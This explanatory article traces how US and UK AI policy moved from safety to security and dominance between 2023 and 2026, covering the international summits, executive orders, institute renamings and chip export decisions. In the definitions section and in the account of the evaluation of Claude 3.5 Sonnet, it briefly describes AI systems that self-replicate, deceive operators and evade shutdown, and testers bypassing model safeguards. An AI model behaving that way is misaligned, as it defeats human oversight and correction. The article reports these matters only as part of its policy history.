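# The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI security and dominance in US and UK policy

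## AI safety in US and UK policy before 2025

In 2025, the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom shifted their approach to advanced artificial intelligence from safety to security and dominance, in both how they described it and what they decided to do about it. In 2023 and 2024, both governments had described the most capable AI systems largely as a hazard and founded institutes to test them. From early 2025, they put more emphasis on securing these systems as an asset and winning the race to lead in AI. That year, the UK replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the US dropped "safety" from the name of its own. President Donald Trump's administration adopted the goal of "AI dominance", by which it means leading the world in AI technology, markets, infrastructure and standards. Observers disagree about how much of the earlier concern with catastrophe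 survived under the new names, partly because "safety" had covered many concerns.

### What the terms mean

In government documents before 2025, AI safety meant preventing harm of any kind from AI systems. It included checking whether a chatbot gave biased advice and whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. AI security, the term favoured since 2025, can mean protecting a country and its citizens from AI-enabled attack, crime and weapons, for instance by finding out whether a model could help a gang break into a hospital's computers. It can also mean protecting AI systems themselves from theft and tampering, for instance by keeping a spy from copying a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers.

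A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, was in the autumn of 2024. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, for example when an extremist with no training in chemistry uses one to get working instructions for a chemical weapon. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot correct or stop. It can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a system copies itself to outside computers and deceives the staff who try to shut it down.

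The hazard frame is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments must test for and guard against this danger, whoever builds the AI. A government that holds this view worries about a dangerous model from California as well as one from Beijing. In November 2023, the American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which reflects this view.

### One week in 2023

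Most of the AI safety policies and institutions in the two countries date from a single week in 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Before the summit closed on 2 November, both governments had announced institutes to test advanced AI.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They saw particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were concerned partly because the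 capabilities of these models were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict. They also listed fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important". The countries made only loose commitments to build shared evidence about the risks and develop policies to match, and they accepted that national approaches might differ.

China agreed to the declaration but did not take part in every session. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss how governments and companies should work together on tests. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement does not list China among those countries.

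That day the British government also launched AISI, the AI Safety Institute, which since February 2025 has been the AI Security Institute. It made permanent a Frontier AI Taskforce that had spent four months building a team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers gave it £100 million to start with. Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and its early tests were to cover four areas:

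- abilities that help malicious people, among them cybercrime, biology, chemistry and large-scale disinformation;
- effects on society, such as biased outputs, discrimination and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of a model's safeguards and the security of its weights;
- loss of control, which meant looking for the ability to deceive operators, to replicate, or to adapt when people try to intervene.

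The founding paper also states, "Both AI safety and security are in scope." Ministers used national security to justify having a state institute. They argued that companies could test their own models, but that some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

The main tool of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the pre-deployment evaluation, which tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release. AISI was not a regulator and could not compel companies to submit to these tests. It would not certify any system as safe, and it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release. In its third progress report, AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment tests and had hired 23 technical researchers. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done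 so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, to support the department's work under Biden's order. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists tasks ranging from developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models to finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content. Officials also intended the institute to coordinate with AISI from the start.

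### Executive Order 14110

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the broadest statement of what "safety" then meant in Washington. In its opening section, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. He then set out eight principles. The principle on safe and secure AI covered biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, while separate principles covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

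For the catastrophic risks the order had a category of its own, the "dual-use foundation model". This was a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
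- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The legal definition thus covered both misuse and loss of control. A model with dangerous capabilities still met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

A company that developed or planned such a model had to report to the government on its training activities, how it protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold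 was 10²³, a thousand times lower, which suggests that the drafters took biological weapons seriously. While NIST was writing its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

The reporting section required disclosure but gave no official the power to stop a release. Other provisions addressed later steps toward an attack. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He also ordered a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar material, since someone who gets a pathogen design from an AI system still needs the physical ingredients. Agencies that funded life-science research were to require their grantees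 to buy only from suppliers who followed the framework.

### Seoul and the network of institutes

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its most concrete result was a set of pledges, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to check whether its models were approaching them, and to publish its method before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

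The companies made a strong promise, but it was voluntary, and they set the thresholds themselves, with "input" from governments "as appropriate".

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union also agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names two dangers: a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight by manipulation, deception or copying itself. The second danger amounts to loss of control. The United States and Britain both signed the agreement, while China attended but is not listed as a signatory.

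Also in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding text of a network of safety institutes. The signatories planned to share information about models and monitor harms and incidents, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members and the US AI Safety Institute as chair.

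Both kinds of concern came up there. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content such as sexual images of children, impersonations and fraud. In the same announcement, NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the US government introduced a taskforce that would test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks. The US AI Safety Institute led the taskforce, which included experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA).

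Rivalry with China was also evident at the meeting. TIME reported that China was absent and that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that safety promotes growth because safety builds trust, trust speeds adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation.

### Safety as national security

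On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the memorandum on AI and national security that Executive Order 14110 had called for. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" and told the intelligence agencies to help protect American AI from foreign spies. Both themes reappeared in Trump's policy a year later.

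The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with private developers for testing. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to assess whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the creation of other models able to do these things. The NSA was to build classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to build them for nuclear and radiological threats. The memorandum also assigned discrimination, bias and privacy to the unclassified tests, "as appropriate", but set no separate deadline for them.

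For example, the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. NIST published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The institutes asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out with software tools, had scientists watch it work, and tried to trick it into answering malicious requests. They then compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models.

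The results were mixed and, by later standards, modest. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly less than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. It also solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in a separate British set, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. On multiple-choice questions about biological research it mostly fell well short of human experts, though it sometimes beat them when given access to specialist software. American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks, and British testers found that people could "routinely" do the same. Both institutes called the findings preliminary because they had had little time for testing.

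The four areas in that summary were biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Bias and misinformation were not included, although both institutes' remits covered such issues. One evaluation cannot represent all of the institutes' work in 2024, but in this joint test the testers had already concentrated on weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, while both governments spoke of safety in the broadest sense.

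### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which repealed many of Biden's orders and opens with an attack on diversity programmes and border policy. Section 2(ggg) revoked the AI order, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended the instruction to collect reports from developers. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to draw up an action plan and review everything that agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). The US AI Safety Institute kept its name until June.

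| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan. |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance speaks. |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the repeal of Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chip exports. |
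| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department replaces the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |
| December 2025 | The network of institutes drops "safety" from its name. |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. |
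| 2026 | Executive Order 14409 introduces the "covered frontier model", which a classified threshold for cyber abilities defines. |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI. |
| By December 2026 | The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. |

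## The Paris summit and Vance's case for opportunity over safety

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, world leaders met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. On the second day, 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told them why the US government no longer wanted to build AI policy around safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, for largely different reasons.

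### From safety to action

France hosted its summit jointly with India and called it the AI Action Summit, whereas the British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit. "Action" meant mainly adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic mood. The agenda covered innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries.

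The Paris summit was also much bigger. Sunak's government had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, most of which had advanced AI of their own, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Its size made agreement harder but suited Macron, who was courting investors and announced more than €109 billion in commitments for AI in France.

People who worked on catastrophic risk met mostly at the roughly 100 side events. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, presented the first International AI Safety Report at several of them, having published it with more than a hundred contributors a week earlier. CSIS found that many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish their methods for handling severe risks had done so, but none presented its method in Paris, where they preferred to show new products.

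### The declaration

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and international coordination. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

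The summit's signatories still wanted AI to be "safe", agreed that its benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. CSIS therefore went slightly too far when it concluded that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the summit's official documents. However, the only risks the signatories specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. They did not mention catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape human control, all of which governments had named at the earlier summits.

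Counts of the signatories to the AI Action Summit statement vary, but China is on every list. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. Another copy of the statement has 73 names because it includes organizations such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face, and lists Estonia twice.

### Two refusals

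The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. According to a second-hand account from CSIS, American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is consistent with the administration's repeal of diversity programmes on its first day in office.

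Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security", according to a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

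The Americans apparently thought the declaration contained too much global governance, while the British complained that it was too vague on the subject. Some doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US", but UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal to sign partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the Americans.

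The official reason has some substance, because the declaration omits the security dangers that Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit. But it is less convincing as an explanation for refusing to sign. The declaration covers only civil uses of AI, but according to a note in the text, so did previous summits, the first of which Britain had run. Britain also had a motive to stay close to Washington, because Trump had just decided on steel tariffs that would hit British exporters. None of this proves that ministers followed the American lead.

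### What Vance said

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, needed less than a minute to announce his subject. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about "AI safety", which he recalled as the title of the conference a couple of years before. Gatherings about new technology were often too "risk averse", he thought, and AI called for the opposite attitude. He then made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Other countries were welcome as partners and customers.
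- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's other conversations.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and his government would not let American AI become a tool of censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and raise their wages. It would "never replace human beings".

Vance complained that friendly countries were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids just as the AI industry needed it. In his best-known line, he said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

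Vance criticised two European laws by name. They were the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Neither law is about dangerous AI models. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, which is partly about them, or name any test or reporting duty that he considered excessive.

### The argument and its evidence

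Vance's argument is scattered across the speech and is stronger when put together. Relative to its size, a small firm pays far more than a large one to comply with a complicated rule. Large firms can therefore live with heavy regulation and may even ask for it, because it keeps competitors out. Meanwhile, the public waits longer for better medicine and higher productivity, and nobody counts the delay as a harm. Rules also bind only the countries that adopt them, so if democracies slow their own companies down, authoritarian states will supply the world's AI instead. Vance only hinted at this last step, but the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* says outright that hobbled American companies would leave a void for autocratic governments to fill.

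Vance claimed that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often" those already ahead in the market, and said leaders should ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. That is a fair question, but he gave no examples, and the company heads in Paris did not all take the position he suggested. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", as did many researchers worried about catastrophic risk. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, also a major incumbent, said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

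The argument also fits some rules better than others. Small firms do have to comply with the GDPR, and Vance said that some companies had blocked European users to avoid it. But the computing thresholds for Biden's reporting duty were so high that it applied mainly to the largest developers and exempted almost all of the "startups and the grad students" Vance wanted to protect.

Vance's one piece of quantitative evidence was an estimate, which turned out to be too low, that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. A year later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the planned 2026 spending of just four American companies at nearly $700 billion (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The money did go to America. Light regulation may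 have attracted it, but chips, capital and talent could also explain it. Vance credited an "open regulatory environment" for the American lead, but he was speaking three weeks into Trump's term, and Biden's order had been in force for most of the previous fifteen months, so either the order had done little damage or the lead was strong enough to survive it.

To support the claim about rivals, R Street pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose latest model had just come close to the best American ones in some respects. That is good evidence that China was close behind, but it does little to show that safety rules had helped China catch up, because Biden's order gave officials no power to stop an American release.

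The rest of Vance's case was mostly prediction, and he could not know that AI would never replace workers. He did have an example of bias, the image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, but that error has no bearing on whether governments should test if models can help with weapons.

### Adversaries, chips and a sabre

About ten minutes into the speech, Vance turned to authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen AI and were using it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said his government would block such efforts, "full stop". It would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with its allies to extend these protections, and keep adversaries from "attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He also warned against cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, citing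 surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

This statement concerns AI security in both senses of the term, and it implies that the speaker thought AI could do harm.

Vance closed by recalling that the day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. It made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. He included AI among the things people might consider dangerous, and warned that holding back would endanger what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. This did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters". R Street and the US Chamber of Commerce did not quote that concession when they praised the speech, and the BBC also left it out of its report.

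Vance accepted that AI could give hostile states threatening capabilities, and his remedy was to deny them the technology. He rejected precaution applied to American developers. This breaks with the hazard frame, in which a dangerous model is a problem whoever builds it, because Vance treated the danger as depending on who had the technology.

The comparison with a sword also leaves out loss of control, because a sword can be stolen or misused but cannot act against its owner. Vance did not mention that risk. Nor did he discuss a criminal or terrorist using an American model to make a weapon, which export controls on chips would not prevent. Leaving these subjects out of a fifteen-minute speech does not mean he denied the risks. Still, he said nothing about testing models before release, at a time when rumours were circulating in Paris that the US AI Safety Institute would soon lose the word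 "safety" from its name.

### Supporters and the European reply

R Street welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution and the end of a "one-month course-correction" in American policy. In its view, the earlier summits had given a platform to groups that wanted to slow or pause AI, and Biden's approach had been "fundamentally fear-based". It also read the speech as an offer to Europe, which could still join the Americans in keeping AI from being used for repression if it stopped punishing American companies.

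The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), a policy director there, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" and took the renaming of the British institute as a sign that other countries agreed. The Chamber's own position was more moderate than this praise suggests. It wanted to rely mainly on existing law, with new rules in proportion to risk. Richards was at least as worried about Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, where legislators were considering AI laws on the European model, and he asked Congress for a single national strategy.

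Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, answered Vance immediately, though he had left the room. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) still counted Paris as the third summit "on AI safety". She argued that AI needs public confidence and "has to be safe", and that "safety is in the interest of business". She defended the AI Act on grounds Vance might have respected, saying it gives companies one set of safety rules, instead of 27, for 450 million people. A single set could well be cheaper for a small firm.

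She also conceded a good deal, promising to cut red tape and announcing a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion to come from industry and investors. She mentioned rules and regulations only once in her speech, according to Birchard's *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (2025), written for the German broadcaster DW. Macron also defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," but he promised to simplify the rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

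Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, a German charity, told Birchard she feared that the new mood would keep Europe from taking enforcement seriously. In 2026 the EU did postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect that August, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). European companies had been asking for relief before Vance spoke, so his speech can explain only part of the delay.

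### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. About 300,000 people attended, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026 emphasises international cooperation to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2026) reported that 86 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund had endorsed the declaration, and a few more did so later. This time the United States and Britain both endorsed it.

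The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", whereas the adjectives used in Paris had included "safe". The passage on trustworthy systems mentions security repeatedly but never safety, and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Indian and foreign AI companies separately made two voluntary commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) classes as safety commitments.

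| Summit | Dangers that governments named | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Signed | Signed | Attended, not listed as a signatory |
| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to information integrity | Refused | Refused | Signed |
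| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unspecified "potential security aspects" | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Kratsios, who led the American delegation, credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. He repeated the argument that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents, and added that it also shuts out developing countries. He went further than Vance, who had asked for international rules that foster AI, by telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The United States could still sign the declaration because it was not binding.

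But Kratsios argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that earning this trust requires some regulation. Raimondo had made nearly the same case for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. They differed on what the rules would cover, with Kratsios listing children, censorship, intellectual property and workers but leaving out weapons and loss of control.

### The network of institutes

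The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. At its launch in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced systems and propose ways to reduce harm. Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which it justifies mainly by saying that testing should increase trust and adoption. The network's stated aims no longer include proposing ways to reduce harm.

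All ten founding members stayed, including the United States. Britain took over as coordinator, though Brookings still described the United States as holding that role three months later.

The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, written for outside organisations that test models, covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, since a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. The members planned to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Their work still covered dangerous capabilities. In a paper for the network, the Canadian institute, which has kept "Safety" in its name, argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold test data on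 cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

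## What AI dominance means as a US goal

AI dominance was already official US policy when Vance spoke in Paris. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its one-sentence policy statement commits the country to "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security.

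### A word without a definition

Trump did not define dominance. The order's definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines by reference to an existing law. In the title and opening section he wrote of "leadership", which is a weaker idea, since a country can lead by a small margin. He used "dominance" for the policy itself without explaining whether he meant anything more by it.

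The term "dominance", though undefined, immediately became the test for which of Biden's safety measures would stay. Trump's advisers had to review Biden-era measures and identify any that were inconsistent with the new policy or might "present obstacles to" it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

Officials have since used the term somewhat inconsistently. The order's "sustain" implies that the United States already had dominance in January 2025, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes the country as in a race to "achieve" it. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, as excerpted in ThreatCluster's *US executive orders*, opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains", which treats AI as a means to a much broader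 dominance.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce justifies the new term on its *Super Intelligence* page by citing the "continuously advancing technological frontier".

### Five aims under one name

In practice, officials have pursued at least five aims as AI dominance or leadership, and each has official acts behind it:

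- Building the best models. Trump presented Executive Order 14179 as a way to clear barriers to American innovation. The Commerce Department later told CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
- Having the most computing power and energy. On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure and put his own, Executive Order 14318, in its place, as notes in Counsel Stack record. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with private companies to bring new power and technology infrastructure to federal land in southern Ohio.
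- Selling the largest share of the world's AI chips and models. The Commerce Department justified chip exports to the Gulf on the ground that they would promote "continued American AI dominance".
- Controlling technical standards, the shared specifications that let products work together and let buyers compare them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI the job of working with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.
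- Gaining a military advantage. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for military AI dominance. His department also keeps a list of companies that it believes work with China's armed forces.

These aims often support one another. New power plants supply the data centres that train better models, and better models sell more easily abroad. But the aims sometimes conflict, most clearly over the export of advanced chips.

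### What a chip sale does

Suppose Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the leading AI chips, sells 100,000 of them to a Chinese internet company. American market share rises. The buyer's engineers keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, which makes a later switch to Chinese chips more expensive, and Chinese chipmakers lose an order that would have paid for their next design. Someone who defines dominance as market share or control of standards would count the sale as a gain.

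The same chips can train models that compete with American ones, and the Chinese armed forces may benefit from the results. The sale may also draw on a limited supply. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make such chips and that the special memory they need is also scarce. The sale is a loss for someone who thinks of dominance as better models, more computing power or military strength.

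Which effect is larger depends mostly on what the buyer would do without American chips. If Chinese factories could soon supply equally good chips in the same numbers, refusing to sell would cost Nvidia revenue and barely slow China. If they could not, each shipment would help China close the gap. Both sides of the American argument therefore rely on forecasts of Chinese chipmaking, which are hard to check.

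### The Gulf

The administration first applied the market-share idea on a large scale in the Gulf. In May 2025 it repealed Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips, and the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus is planned to hold five gigawatts of data centres, starting with one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Commerce Department called it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the Emirati company that signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, leads the investor group with American partners.

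In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, then Nvidia's most advanced.

David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, defended such deals by arguing that Gulf states would buy Chinese technology if they could not buy American. That is plausible, given how much money they have. But a chip in a friendly country can still serve a Chinese user. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). None of those countries is in the Gulf, but remote access would work with any data centre that has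 an internet connection.

### China

Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. Biden had required licences for the most powerful chips since 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. It reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

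In October 2025 Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. He said afterwards that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell but much stronger than the H20, and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 letting officials consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

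Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made these figures public on 19 November 2026. The approved total is more than ten times the number in the Gulf approval a year earlier, although the Gulf chips were newer.

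The licences ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The conflict between the aims is unusually plain here, because one department was licensing sales to companies that another had marked as a military concern. However, some of the buyers joined the list only after they had their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia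 H200 Exports to China*.

However, the US approval records carry the words "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far.

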